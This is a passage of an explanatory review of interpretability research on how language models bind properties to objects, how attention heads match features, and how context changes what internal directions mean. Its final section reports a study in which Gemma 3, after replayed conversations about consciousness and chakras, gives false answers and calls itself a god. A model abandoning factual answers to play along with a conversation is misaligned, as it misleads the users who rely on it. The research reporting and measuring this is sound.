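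The IDs also work across tasks. In a task with three people and three countries, Feng and Steinhardt erased the IDs, which reduced accuracy to about chance (0.33), and then inserted replacements. IDs from the same task restored accuracy to 0.88. IDs from questions about coloured shapes raised it to 0.71, but IDs from a task with longer biographical descriptions raised it only to 0.47. In the LLaMA and Pythia families, these interventions worked better in larger models. However, one question-answering task relied on a different mechanism, which they call direct binding.

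Each of these activations is a plain sum, and neither Alice's nor France's contains anything about the other. The pairing exists only because the IDs at the two positions match, and it has no effect until attention compares them (the next section explains how).

### Dark matter

Wattenberg and Viégas use "dark matter" for information that a search for meaningful directions would miss. The rare products in a tensor scheme and binding IDs may both be examples. Binding IDs only have to be far enough apart from each other, so they could be effectively random from one text to the next, with no meaning of their own. An SAE would then find no recurring direction to label.

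Feng and Steinhardt's results are compatible with this. Mixtures of valid IDs were usually valid too, even with negative weights, and the model made mistakes only when two IDs were close together. Later work suggests that the IDs are more regular in practice. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave Llama2-7B texts that place seven objects in seven boxes, and found a direction in the middle layers that follows the order of mention. They moved the first box's activation along this direction in six steps. In one text, the objects were, in order, coffee, stone, map, coat, string, watch and meat. The model's answer changed from coffee to stone, map, map, string, watch and meat, which matches the list except that map replaces coat.

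Feng and Steinhardt also found that the answers barely changed when they altered the position information so that the two people appeared to have swapped places. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but the two are consistent if the model assigns IDs by order of mention and each ID then stays with its activation, even when the activation's apparent position changes.

An SAE could well have a latent for "third item in a list", so SAEs may partly capture IDs based on order. But that latent wouldn't show which box holds the map. Finding the right box requires comparing the map's ID with each box's ID.

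### Following a pointer

In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct uses such IDs. The model reads a story in which two characters each fill a container with a drink, then answers a question about what one character believes a container holds. The researchers propose that the model keeps two copies of an ordering ID. It stores one copy, the address, with the drink and moves the other, the pointer, to the final token, where attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves the drink.

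To test this, they copied the final token's activation from one story into another. In the receiving story, the first drink was beer and the right answer was the second drink, coffee. In the other story, the right answer was the first drink, tea. When the copied activation came from a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, because it had already retrieved the word. When it came from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer", which was wrong for both stories. At those layers, the activation must have carried something like "the first drink" rather than the drink itself.

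Prakash and colleagues found the same kind of lookup one step earlier. The ordering IDs of the character and the container reach the drink's token in layers 33 to 38. The model retrieves the drink's own ID by matching them with the IDs in the question. They tested only two-character stories for which the model had answered correctly.

### Longer lists

Order of mention becomes a poor guide to which property belongs to which object as a list grows from two items to twenty. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that they combine order of mention with two other mechanisms.

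The method again copies the final token's activation from one text into another, but the texts are designed so that each mechanism would produce a different answer. In the receiving text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves. In the other text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

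| Mechanism | What the copied activation carries | Answer in the receiving text |
|---|---|---|
| Positional | The second pair | Jam |
| Lexical | Whatever goes with Ann | Ale |
| Reflexive | A pointer to "pie" | Pie |
| None of these | Nothing that affects the answer | Tea |

With 20 groups, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone for the first and last groups, but accounted for only about 20% of answers for the middle groups. There, the model's answer often came from a group near the one that the copied activation indicated. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. Of the two, the lexical mechanism dominated when the answer came last in its group, and the reflexive mechanism when it came first.

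Each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. In "Tim loves tea", the token "tea" can therefore store information about Tim, but "Tim" can't store anything about tea. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model has to get a pointer to Tim from the earlier "tea" and follow it, because it can't search for a name labelled "tea". Blocking attention from "tea" in such a question to the earlier "tea" and the token after it reduced accuracy to 6%. In questions that use the lexical mechanism, blocking attention from the question's key word to all the listed items left accuracy at 90%.

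A copied pointer to "pie" and a copied answer "pie" would look the same in the table. To tell them apart, Gur-Arieh and colleagues changed the second text so that its answer was "cod", a word missing from the receiving text. The model didn't answer "cod", which is what one would expect if the activation held a pointer. One layer later, after retrieval, the same procedure did produce "cod".

They summarised the results in a formula for the score of each candidate i:

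$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

The first term is a bell curve centred on the position i_P, and its width σ varies with that position. The other two terms add to the candidates that the lexical and reflexive mechanisms favour, by amounts that depend on where those candidates are. For gemma-2-2b-it, the formula's predicted probabilities had a similarity of 0.95 to the model's (1 would be identical). Assuming that the model always picks the exact position scored 0.44, worse than giving every candidate the same probability (0.50). Without the positional term, the formula scored about 0.67. These scores compare averages over 150 interventions, so they don't measure how often the formula predicts individual answers correctly.

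The additive formula isn't quite right, because the mechanisms interact. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found that the lexical signal is stronger near the position the positional mechanism selects and weaker near the reflexive mechanism's candidate.

The lexical and reflexive mechanisms fail if the word they refer to is missing, and the model then relies on a noisy estimate of position. With 10,000 tokens of filler between the groups, the positional signal almost vanished for the first half of the list, except for the first group, and the lexical signal weakened too. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may be why models often overlook information in the middle of long texts. *Seeing to Generalize* (2026) reports that positional binding also tends to fail on texts longer than those in training. In its experiments, models trained only on text relied on position, while models also trained on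 images switched to a mechanism the paper calls symbolic.

### Several properties for each object

A single ordering ID isn't enough when each object has several properties. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (Dai, Heinzerling and Inui, 2026) gives an example in which Sean comes from Phoenix and lives in Perm, while Jose was born in Austin and lives in Berlin. "Berlin" needs two labels, one for the second person and one for the second relation. In Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, a linear readout recovered both labels almost perfectly from the activations of the place names, using only a few dimensions. Plotted in two of these dimensions, the activations form a grid, with people along one axis and relations along the other.

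The team then moved the activation of a word such as "Berlin" to 10,000 points across this plane and asked the indirect question "If Sean goes with Perm, what goes with Jose?" The score for "Berlin" was highest when its activation was in the cell for the second person and second relation, and fell gradually with distance from the cell's centre. Disturbing the activations within the plane greatly reduced accuracy, while disturbing them in a random plane had little or no effect.

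Two coordinates are enough to produce the grid, even though it looks like a tensor product, with one cell per combination. "Second person" shifts the activation along one axis and "second relation" shifts it along the other, so the labels can add, as in matrix binding. A dictionary might still learn a separate latent for each cell, for the same reason that it learns one for blue squares.

### What makes networks learn to bind

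In *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, Li and Webb (2026) trained small networks from scratch on sequences such as "Alice friendly Bob tall Bob", where the right continuation is "tall". The actual tokens were arbitrary, with new pairings each time. They measured how often swapping the binding IDs made a network output the other attribute.

The swap worked 100% of the time when the training data were varied. It worked 44% of the time when each token appeared in training only as an entity or only as an attribute, and 23% of the time when the vocabulary had five tokens. Less varied data presumably let the model learn shortcuts that depend on particular tokens.

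A network made only of MLP layers also reached 100%, so binding by ID doesn't require attention, although Li and Webb don't know how that network does it. It received the whole sequence as one long vector, but the MLP layers in a language model process each position separately, so they can compare two IDs only after attention has brought both to the same position.

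## How attention matches features at two positions

Attention heads can compare two positions directly because the score that sets how much one token attends to another multiplies features at the first position by features at the second. The QK circuit, named after the queries and keys it compares, computes this score. A separate part of the head, the OV circuit, determines what the head copies from the positions it attends to.

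### One term for every pair of latents

To compute a score, a head multiplies the activation at the current position, x_q, by a matrix W_Q to get a query. It multiplies the activation at an earlier position, x_k, by a matrix W_K to get a key. The score is the inner product of the two (heads also divide it by a constant, left out here):

$$s = (W_Q x_q)\cdot(W_K x_k) = x_q^{T}\, W_{QK}\, x_k, \qquad W_{QK} = W_Q^{T} W_K$$

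This expression is bilinear, meaning that if either activation stays fixed, the score is a weighted sum of the other's components. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, use this to break a score into parts. They replace each activation with the latents an SAE finds in it, plus the SAE's constant vector b and an error vector e for whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct:

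$$x_q = \sum_i z_i d_i + b + e, \qquad x_k = \sum_j z'_j d_j + b + e'$$

Multiplying out gives one term for every pair of latents:

$$s = \sum_{i,j} z_i\, z'_j\,(d_i^{T} W_{QK}\, d_j) + \text{terms containing } b,\ e \text{ or } e'$$

If 50 latents are active at each position, each side has 52 parts, which gives 2,704 terms. Of these, 2,500 pair one latent with another. Kamath and colleagues call the terms QK attributions and list them by size. The number in brackets is the same in every text, while z_i and z'_j depend on the text.

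Suppose a head gives these scores when each feature has strength 1:

| | Key: banana | Key: cherry | Key: neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query: yellow | 2 | −2 | 0 |
| Query: red | −2 | 2 | 0 |
| Query: neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

"Yellow" has no effect on the score if the key contains neither fruit, and "banana" has no effect if the query contains neither colour. Together they add 2, so their interaction is 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2. If the only other position the head can attend to has a score of 0, the head puts 88% of its attention on "banana" for a "yellow" query and 12% for a "red" query.

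A dictionary could list "yellow" at one position and "banana" at the other, but whether attention matches them depends on W_QK, which the dictionary doesn't describe.

### Why a head attends to "Sally"

Kamath and colleagues applied the expansion to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their earlier attribution graphs, which map how active features influence one another on a single prompt, took the attention patterns as given. Such a graph could show that the model answered "B" because it attended to the token "B", but not why it attended to that token.

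A model has many heads, so the first step is to find the ones that matter. For a latent s at one position and a latent t in the next layer at another, the contribution of head h to the link between them is

$$L_h = z_s\, z_t\,(d_t^{T}\, W_{OV}^{h}\, d_s)\, A_h$$

where W_OV is the matrix for what the head copies, and A_h is the attention it pays from t's position to s's. Kamath and colleagues call this the head loading. They trained SAEs at every layer so that each link would cross only one layer of heads, since the number of routes through several layers grows exponentially. The drawback is that links through MLP layers are no longer linear, so they may hold only for the prompt under study.

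One prompt was "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model continues with "Sally". The heads with high loadings were induction heads. Their scores combined a general tendency to attend to names with a more specific match for the names of aunts and uncles. Kamath and colleagues removed the latent for such names from the "Sally" token, but only inside the QK circuits of those heads (roughly 3–10% of all heads). The model then stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. Kamath and colleagues suspect that the intervention needed so many heads because later heads compensate when earlier ones stop attending. When they froze the attention of all other heads, intervening on fewer than half as many was enough.

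In a variant with "Aunt Mary Sue", attention matches two pairs of features at once. At the second "Mary", the query's latent for "Mary" interacted with a key latent for the token after "Mary". Latents for the names of aunts and uncles also interacted with each other. The cross terms, such as "Mary" with "name of an aunt", were weak. If the heads compared only one direction in the query with one direction in the key, the cross terms would be strong too, so W_QK must use at least two directions on each side.

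Some large terms match a feature with a constant vector instead of another feature. When the model answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the important heads matched a "correct answer" latent on the key side with the query's constant vector, so they attend to correct answers whatever the query contains. A second term, from a query latent for multiple-choice questions, increased this preference. Kamath and colleagues tested the mechanism by weakening the "correct answer" latent on the right option and strengthening it on a wrong one, and they report that the resulting changes in the model's answer supported it.

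### Is a banana yellow?

The same study found heads that check whether two things go together. When asked to answer yes or no to "The color of a banana is yellow?", Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Yes", or "No" if the prompt says red. Kamath and colleagues expected the model to work out the color of a banana and compare it with the stated color, but found no clear evidence that it does.

They traced each answer backwards. "Yes" came from a "correct answer" latent, which got its input from a latent for plausible properties of things. "No" came from a latent for false statements about equalities, which got its input from a latent for discordant statements. The "plausible properties" and "discordant statements" latents were each active in only one of the two prompts, yet both received strong input from the "banana" token. The latents on that token were nearly the same in both prompts, and many were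 as generic as "noun after a descriptor". These latents did not explain why one prompt led to "Yes" and the other to "No".

Concordance heads carried the information in the yellow prompt, and discordance heads carried it in the red prompt. According to the QK attributions, this was because "yellow" in the query and "banana" in the key raised the concordance heads' score and lowered the discordance heads' score, while "red" and "banana" did the reverse. The table above shows a simplified concordance head, and reversing all its signs gives a discordance head.

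Kamath and colleagues tested this on the yellow prompt by weakening one "yellow" latent and strengthening one "red" latent in only the query input to these heads. The concordance heads attended less to "banana", the discordance heads attended more, and the answer flipped to "No", even at moderate strengths. In other tests, scaling the output of a single head of either kind was enough to flip the answer, and scaling several had a stronger effect.

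Flipping "No" to "Yes" through the concordance heads required a stronger intervention than flipping "Yes" to "No" through the discordance heads. This may be because each concordance head checks a different aspect of the statement and a "Yes" requires all of them to find a match, while a single clear mismatch is enough for a "No".

The same heads also seem to check arithmetic. The model accepts "18+5=23" and rejects "18+6=23". At the token "23", a latent for numbers spaced 5 apart was active. Its interaction with "5" raised the concordance heads' score, and its interaction with "6" lowered it. These effects were again reversed in the discordance heads. Here too, Kamath and colleagues found no clear evidence that the model first computes the sum.

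This doesn't rule out an earlier step in which the model recalls what colour bananas are. The eigenvalues of W_QK were mostly positive for the concordance heads and mostly negative for the discordance heads. A positive eigenvalue means a direction scores positively against itself, which suggests that concordance heads work partly by matching the same feature at both positions. That would work well if earlier layers had already added something about yellowness to the "banana" activation.

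After the heads attend, their OV circuits write the result, either "plausible property" or "discordant statement", at the position of the colour word, where an SAE can detect it.

Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026), in *HeadVis*, found another head in the same model that responds to mismatches. They generated 185 sentences that each list five cities as being in one country, although one of them isn't. In 98% of the sentences, the country's token attended more to the foreign city than to any other city. The head's weights explain this. The activations for a country and its own cities point in slightly similar directions before the head acts, with an average cosine similarity of 0.17. But the similarity between the country's query and its own cities' keys is −0.47, compared with 0.01 for foreign cities.

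In ordinary text, the same head was much harder to understand. In a passage about a trip to Zambia, "Ivory" (from "Ivory Coast") attended strongly to an unrelated "a". The reason was not visible in the words themselves, but the largest QK attribution paired an Ivory Coast latent with a Zambia latent that an earlier head had written at the position of "a". Replacing "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia" reduced the attention from 0.87 to 0.08.

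### What a list of scores leaves out

QK attributions explain a single score, but attention depends on all the scores together. The softmax function raises e to the power of each score and divides by the total, so raising one position's score reduces the attention to the others. A position with a score of 3 gets 95% of the attention if the only other position has a score of 0, but 12% if the other has a score of 5. Kamath and colleagues can calculate the terms at the other positions too, but they have no automatic way to pick out the ones that matter. Luger and colleagues point out that a head could implement "attend to A if present, otherwise B" just by giving A higher scores, which studying one pair of tokens at a time would not reveal.

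*Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (Franco, Loughridge and Crovella, 2026) uses a partial remedy called relative attention. It subtracts the average score of all other positions from a position's score, so anything that raises every score equally cancels out. The result can still be broken into terms, because it equals the score computed from the position's key activation minus the average key activation of the other positions.

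Many models rotate their queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so W_QK is effectively different for each distance between tokens. The basic expansion omits this effect. In the "Aunt Sally" case, Kamath and colleagues also left open how a head would choose the most recent of several names with titles.

Terms that contain the SAE's errors have no interpretation, so the multiple-choice analysis could not explain how the model identifies 1945 as the correct answer. The "correct answer" latent seemed to combine information about 1945 with information about the end of the war, but the input from other tokens was in these error terms.

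Even a clear attribution doesn't give a general rule. Luger and colleagues studied a head that links the two tokens of a year, such as "1" and "776". The attributions suggested that the head would do this for every year from 1000 to 1999. When they tested each year, the head attended strongly only for years up to 1986.

### Finding matches without a dictionary

Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, avoid SAE errors by not using an SAE. Their method starts with a feature that the researcher has chosen. For each query q, they take one key that matches the query on this feature and another that doesn't, keeping everything else the same as far as possible. They then average the outer product of query and key over many examples of each kind and subtract:

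$$\Delta C = \mathbb{E}[\,q\,k^{T} \mid \text{match}\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,q\,k^{T} \mid \text{no match}\,]$$

To see how this isolates a feature, suppose queries and keys have two coordinates, each always 1 or −1, and the chosen feature is the first. If the keys match on it, the product of the two first coordinates is always 1. If they don't, it is always −1. All the other products average zero when the second coordinates are independent, so

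$$\Delta C = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix}-1&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Only the first coordinate remains. For larger matrices, singular value decomposition splits ΔC into a sum of pieces, each pairing one query direction with one key direction. The number of pieces needed, called the rank, is the number of dimensions the feature takes up. Lee and colleagues keep enough pieces to account for 99% of the matrix's squared size.

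They first tested the method on a single head trained to pick the correct position out of 16 by matching two hidden variables. The method recovered the number of dimensions of each variable unless the two together had more dimensions than the head. In that case, the head stored them in superposition and the estimates were wrong. Swapping the coordinates of two keys within both recovered subspaces moved all the attention from one position to the other. Swapping them in random subspaces of the same size usually had a much smaller effect.

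They then applied it to Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 4B. In one task, each prompt listed items from several categories and ended with a request for one category, such as fruit. In Llama, each of five categories took up a single dimension, and queries and keys for the same category lined up. Swapping coordinates within the five-dimensional subspace moved much, but not all, of the attention from, say, a fruit to an animal, so the heads must also use other features.

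In a second task, Lee and colleagues tested binding with prompts that place nine objects in nine boxes. As described in the previous section, models find the right box partly by order of mention and partly by the identity of the object. The researchers found a separate subspace for each, usually with 2 or 3 dimensions for order and 9 or 10 for identity. Changing either one moved some of the attention to another box, and changing both moved most of it. They also divided each attention score into a part due to order, a part due to identity, and an unexplained remainder. If the two subspaces overlap, the division depends on which part the researcher removes first.

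The researcher has to know in advance what to look for, and the method returns features of whatever size the researcher defined. In the toy test, a head with enough capacity treated each coordinate of a hidden variable as a separate feature, but the method still reported the variable as one unit. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that these human-defined features may not be the units the model uses. The 9 or 10 dimensions for identity could therefore be one feature or several.

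Franco and colleagues look for the units in the weights instead, by applying singular value decomposition to W_QK. They trained a toy model in which a head should attend only when one feature is in the query and another is in the key. The trained head used a single pair of singular vectors for this, and the vectors lined up with the two features. The features in real models are unknown, so they tested whether a few singular vectors account for most of the attention between two tokens, as they should if singular vectors line up with features. In heads of Pythia-160M that help identify which person a sentence refers to, 1 to 4 singular vectors were typically enough to rebuild the relative attention. Randomly rotating the singular vectors removed this pattern. The result is good evidence that attention between any two tokens depends on few directions, but it doesn't show what those directions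 mean.

### When one function is spread over several heads

All these methods study heads one at a time, which works only if a head is a sensible unit. A single head can have several functions. Luger and colleagues found one that links the two tokens of a year, links the parts of long words, and attends from one line break to an earlier one. One function may also be spread over several heads, which researchers call attention superposition, by analogy with features that share neurons.

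Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues tested for it in *Progress on Attention*, a set of preliminary notes from Anthropic. They used a dictionary in which each latent moves information between positions. One version let each latent use any weighted mixture of the model's heads, while the other limited it to a single head. The single-head version usually needed two to four times as many active latents to reach the same error, and its latents were harder to interpret.

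This is weaker evidence than it seems. It shows that a dictionary can describe attention more sparsely with spread-out units, but a dictionary can also describe blue squares more sparsely with a latent the model doesn't need. Luger and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the earlier notes, wrote in 2026 that they suspected attention superposition but had no confirmed example in a real language model. They want to see a function that is hard to interpret in any single head but clear when several heads are viewed together.

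A head with several functions isn't evidence of superposition, because the head can write the output of each function along a different direction. Later layers can then distinguish the functions using that head alone, whereas they need other neurons to distinguish the meanings of a neuron, which writes along a single direction.

### Sparse replacement heads

One remedy is to train a larger set of simpler heads to imitate an attention layer. He, Wang and colleagues (2025) describe a version called Lorsa in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*. Each replacement head reads one direction from the positions it attends to and writes one direction, and only the most active heads at each token contribute to the output. They replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000, of which 64 are active at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, they replaced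 the 32 heads in each layer with about 32,000, of which 128 are active at a time.

About a quarter of the replacement heads corresponded to functions spread over several original heads. For example, one that predicts a repeated "you" drew almost equally on two induction heads. An AI model scored how well explanations fitted the replacement heads and comparable SAE latents. The heads scored higher in 6 of 24 comparisons and lower in 3, with no significant difference in the other 15.

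The replacement heads also split arithmetic into simple parts. For "36+62=" in Llama-3.1-8B, three heads carried information about the first number to the final token. One responded to numbers from 27 to 43, another to last digits of 4, 5 or 6, and another to last digits of 6, 7 or 8. Only 36 satisfies all three conditions, so the heads represent it as a combination of three coarser features, and no single head represents it alone.

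Lorsa simplifies what heads copy much more than where they attend. Its QK circuits have as many dimensions as the original ones, and groups of 64 or 128 replacement heads share each circuit. Smaller QK circuits made the imitation much worse. Jermyn and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to rebuild attention patterns from matches between single directions. They could not get close to the original patterns with a reasonable number of active matches, and about a thousand induction features accounted for nearly all of the reconstruction. These failures are compatible with Franco and colleagues' finding, because a head may need only a few directions for each pair of tokens but many different ones across all texts.

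Luger et al. object that replacement heads with one output direction must split functions such as copying across heads, because copying can move almost any content. The examples in He et al. fit this objection, since they include separate induction heads for last names, abbreviations and Italian. Most of the replacement heads were also never active. Even so, Neuronpedia's *Circuit Tracing with Interpretable Attention* already includes Lorsa heads in its attribution graphs for Qwen3-1.7B.

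### Splitting the weights

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) decomposes a model's weights instead of its activations. Each weight matrix is expressed as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents, that each read from one direction and write to one. Training looks for subcomponents such that only a few are needed for any given text. The rest must be removable in any combination, even one chosen to do as much damage as possible.

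If W_Q is a sum of subcomponents u_c v_c^T and W_K is a sum of subcomponents u'_k v'_k^T, the score becomes

$$s = \sum_{c,k} (v_c\cdot x_q)\,(u_c^{T} R_\tau\, u'_k)\,(v'_k\cdot x_k)$$

where R_τ is the rotation for two tokens at distance τ. As in the SAE expansion, there is one term per pair, but the pairs now come from the model's own weights and the formula includes distance. A subcomponent can also act in several heads at once, because W_Q and W_K here cover all the heads in a layer.

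Bushnaq and colleagues applied this to a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. The attention layer they studied most closely used 15 query subcomponents and 48 key subcomponents, giving 720 possible pairs. One pair was active on almost every token and contributed most to the score at short distances. Removing its query half sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended to them strongly, while removing any other query subcomponent made no visible difference. Attending to the previous token is therefore one function spread over several heads. This function doesn't meet Luger and colleagues' stricter standard, because it is easy to recognise in a single head. The heads seem to copy from different parts of the activation, so spreading the function may let the model move more information, although the evidence for this is weak.

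In another pair, the two parts matter only together. The query half responds to linking verbs such as "is" and "seems", but removing it had little effect on the model's output for most of them. It mattered mainly after "it", "there" or "here". Of the two key-side subcomponents it matches, one responds to "it", and the other responds most strongly to "there" but also to "here" and "it". Without one of these words earlier in the text, the query half has nothing to match and barely changes the attention. Together, the parts form a crude detector for phrases like "it is", which also links a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

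The method also seems to avoid feature splitting. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available subcomponents eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas in dictionaries trained to imitate the MLP layers it grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. The difference arises because unneeded subcomponents must be removable in any combination. If training split one subcomponent into many narrow ones, leaving several of them on at once would make the output too large and point it in the wrong direction. The 720 pairs are therefore less likely than SAE latents to be products of the sparsity penalty, but it is unknown whether the method works as well on models thousands of times larger.

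## How the surrounding text changes what a direction stands for

Attention copies information between positions, so the activation at a word also depends on the text before it. "Context dependence" can refer to several resulting effects. A latent for the country Turkey might fire on "Turkey" in a travel guide but not in a recipe. The latent's meaning is fixed, and only its activity depends on context. In other cases the direction itself seems to change meaning, so that high activation along it goes with true statements in one conversation and false ones in another. A model can also build a representation from the prompt alone, for example when a text assigns ordinary words to places on a made-up map.

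A dictionary of fixed directions works well for the Turkey latent but poorly for a direction whose meaning changes with the surrounding text, because each latent has one label for all texts. It also has no entry for an arrangement that exists in only one prompt.

### Shared latents in longer texts

In a preliminary note from September 2025, Anthropic's interpretability team compared the latents active in English texts with those active in their French translations. They measured overlap as the number of latents active in both texts divided by the number active in at least one. Overlap grew with text length. Longer texts might let the model build a fuller representation of the meaning, but they might also activate more latents that fire weakly by mistake or only track position.

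The team compared single sentences to decide between these explanations. In matching paragraphs, the active latents usually overlapped more between the last sentences than between the first, although last sentences aren't longer on average. In unrelated paragraphs, they overlapped less between the last sentences than between the first. Stray or position-tracking latents would have affected both comparisons in the same way, so the active latents probably become more specific to the subject as the text goes on. Each latent could still keep the same meaning throughout.

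### Words arranged by the prompt

In *ICLR: In-Context Learning of Representations*, Park, Lee and colleagues (2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", at random on a four-by-four grid. They gave Llama-3.1-8B a long sequence of these words from a random walk on the grid, so that each word was a neighbour of the one before, and the model had to continue with another neighbour. They averaged each word's recent activations and plotted the 16 averages along the two directions of greatest variation. With enough context, the plot at layer 26 showed the grid. In a version that used a ring instead, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but nearly opposite each other at layer 26, matching their positions on the ring.

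To measure the fit, they used the Dirichlet energy

$$E = \sum_{i,j} A_{ij}\,\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2$$

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. E is small when neighbours have similar activations. It reached its minimum shortly before the model's accuracy began to rise quickly, so Park and colleagues concluded that the model learns the structure first and then uses it.

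They also used a prompt that arranged the days of the week in a new, shuffled ring. The calendar circle learned in training stayed in the first two directions of variation, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth. The model's predictions nevertheless shifted from the calendar order to the new one.

To test whether the model uses these positions, they moved the last word's activation to another word's position by changing only two or three coordinates. The table shows how often the model's top prediction after this move was a neighbour of the target word.

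| Intervention | Ring | Square grid | Hexagonal grid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move two coordinates | 61% | 57% | 30% |
| Move three coordinates | 77% | 68% | 42% |
| None | 20% | 17% | 7% |
| Random vector | 17% | 16% | 6% |

### A map or a by-product?

Andy Arditi gives a simpler explanation in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, a 2026 post for the blog track of the ICLR conference. Induction heads, using input from previous-token heads, predict the word that followed the current one earlier in the text. In a random walk, that word is always a valid neighbour, so the model can make valid predictions without a map.

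Arditi switched off attention heads while Llama-3.1-8B did the grid task. Switching off the 32 strongest induction heads lowered accuracy from about 0.90 to 0.40, and switching off the 32 strongest previous-token heads lowered it to 0.30. Switching off 32 random heads lowered it only to about 0.85. The grid remained visible without the induction heads but broke up without the previous-token heads.

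Previous-token heads could produce the grid by mixing each word's activation with that of the word before it. Suppose ten words form a ring and their original vectors have length one and are at right angles to each other. If each word's average activation is its own vector plus the mean of its two neighbours' vectors, the cosine similarity is 0.67 between neighbours, 0.17 between words two steps apart, and 0 between words further apart. These similarities reflect the ring even though nothing has computed it. Arditi got a clear grid from 16 random vectors with one round of the same mixing. Mixing is an incomplete explanation, because previous-token heads work from the start of the text but the grid appears only late in it.

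Park and colleagues' intervention is inconclusive because moving an activation to another word's position also makes it more similar to that word, and an induction head would then retrieve the words that followed that word.

In *Belief or Circuitry?*, Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026) gave a model text that alternated between stretches of a grid walk and a ring walk through the same 16 words. When the text contained equal amounts of each, both structures appeared in the activations, in orthogonal subspaces. They argue that local copying would have produced a single blend, although running Arditi's mixing step on the same walks would test this. They also computed the average difference between grid and ring activations and added it to the last token of new ring prompts. This moved the model's preference 45% of the way towards grid neighbours, while random directions and directions computed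 from shuffled labels had almost no effect. They conclude that the model both copies transitions and represents which graph it is in.

Whatever produces the arrangement, models make little use of it in other tasks. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) tested OLMo-2-13B and three sizes of Gemma 3. The models predicted valid neighbours well when the walk was part of their own reply, but poorly when it was in the user's message and the reply came a few tokens later, even though the arrangement in the activations was equally good in both cases.

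In a second task, examples of a rule such as "move two squares down" followed the walk. Accuracy on the four-by-four grid reached only about 40%. For one-step rules, guessing a neighbour seen in the walk gives 33%. Some models exceeded 75% when the prompt listed each word's coordinates instead, so the rule wasn't the obstacle. The words' activations also reflected the grid less well in the examples than during the walk.

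Induction therefore explains most of the performance on the original task, and the grid looks more like a by-product of this process than something the model uses to do the task. Kowalyshyn and colleagues' steering result is the best reason to think the grid is more than a by-product.

### Directions that reverse during a conversation

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied directions that already exist before the conversation starts. They gave Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, followed by each possible answer in turn. They then trained a linear probe on the activation at the answer to separate factual from non-factual answers. If φ(q, a) is the probe's score for answer a to question q, their measure is

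$$\text{margin} = \sum_q \big[\varphi(q, a^{+}) - \varphi(q, a^{-})\big]$$

where a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the other one. A negative margin means that the probe mostly ranks the two the wrong way round.

A short "opposite day" prompt with two examples of reversed answers made the margin negative. Such a probe might only have learned which answer the model is supposed to give, so for their main experiments Lampinen and colleagues included opposite-day prompts in the probe's training data. The probe then had to find a direction that worked with and without the reversal.

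They then replayed prewritten conversations to the model. In one, the model discusses its own consciousness. In the other, chosen because its right answers are less debatable, it describes the power of chakras and ends up calling itself a god. The margin for general questions stayed roughly the same, but the margin for questions about the topic of the conversation became negative. The accuracy of the model's own answers changed in a similar way:

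| Questions about | No conversation | After consciousness | After chakras |
|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | 0% |

If the conversation only added its own direction to the activation, it would change the scores of both answers equally and leave the margin unchanged. If the margin for one question instead goes from 3 to −2, the four-term contrast from the first section gives an interaction of −5 between the conversation and the factuality of the answer.

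The reversal also occurred when Gemma wrote its own side of the consciousness conversation. When two copies of a model argued about whether they were conscious, the margin shifted back and forth as the speaker changed. A science-fiction story about a conscious language model had a much weaker effect. After the chakra conversation, one more exchange, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, moved the margin partway back. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play, not a change in the model's knowledge. The effect was somewhat weaker in the 12B model and nearly absent in the 4B model.

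The effect of steering can also reverse with context. At the token before the answer, the team found a direction that normally makes "Yes" more likely when added. Adding it after the chakra conversation made "Yes" less likely, but adding it after the consciousness conversation had the usual effect. The margins measure a different direction, and it is unknown whether that direction influences the model's answers. The team also tested only a handful of conversations.

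### Was the label too narrow?

The model's feature may be stable, and researchers may have given it the wrong name. If the direction stands for "what the current speaker would assert", its meaning stays the same and only its agreement with the truth changes. Choosing better basic features then removes the interaction, as it did for the matching tiles in the first section.

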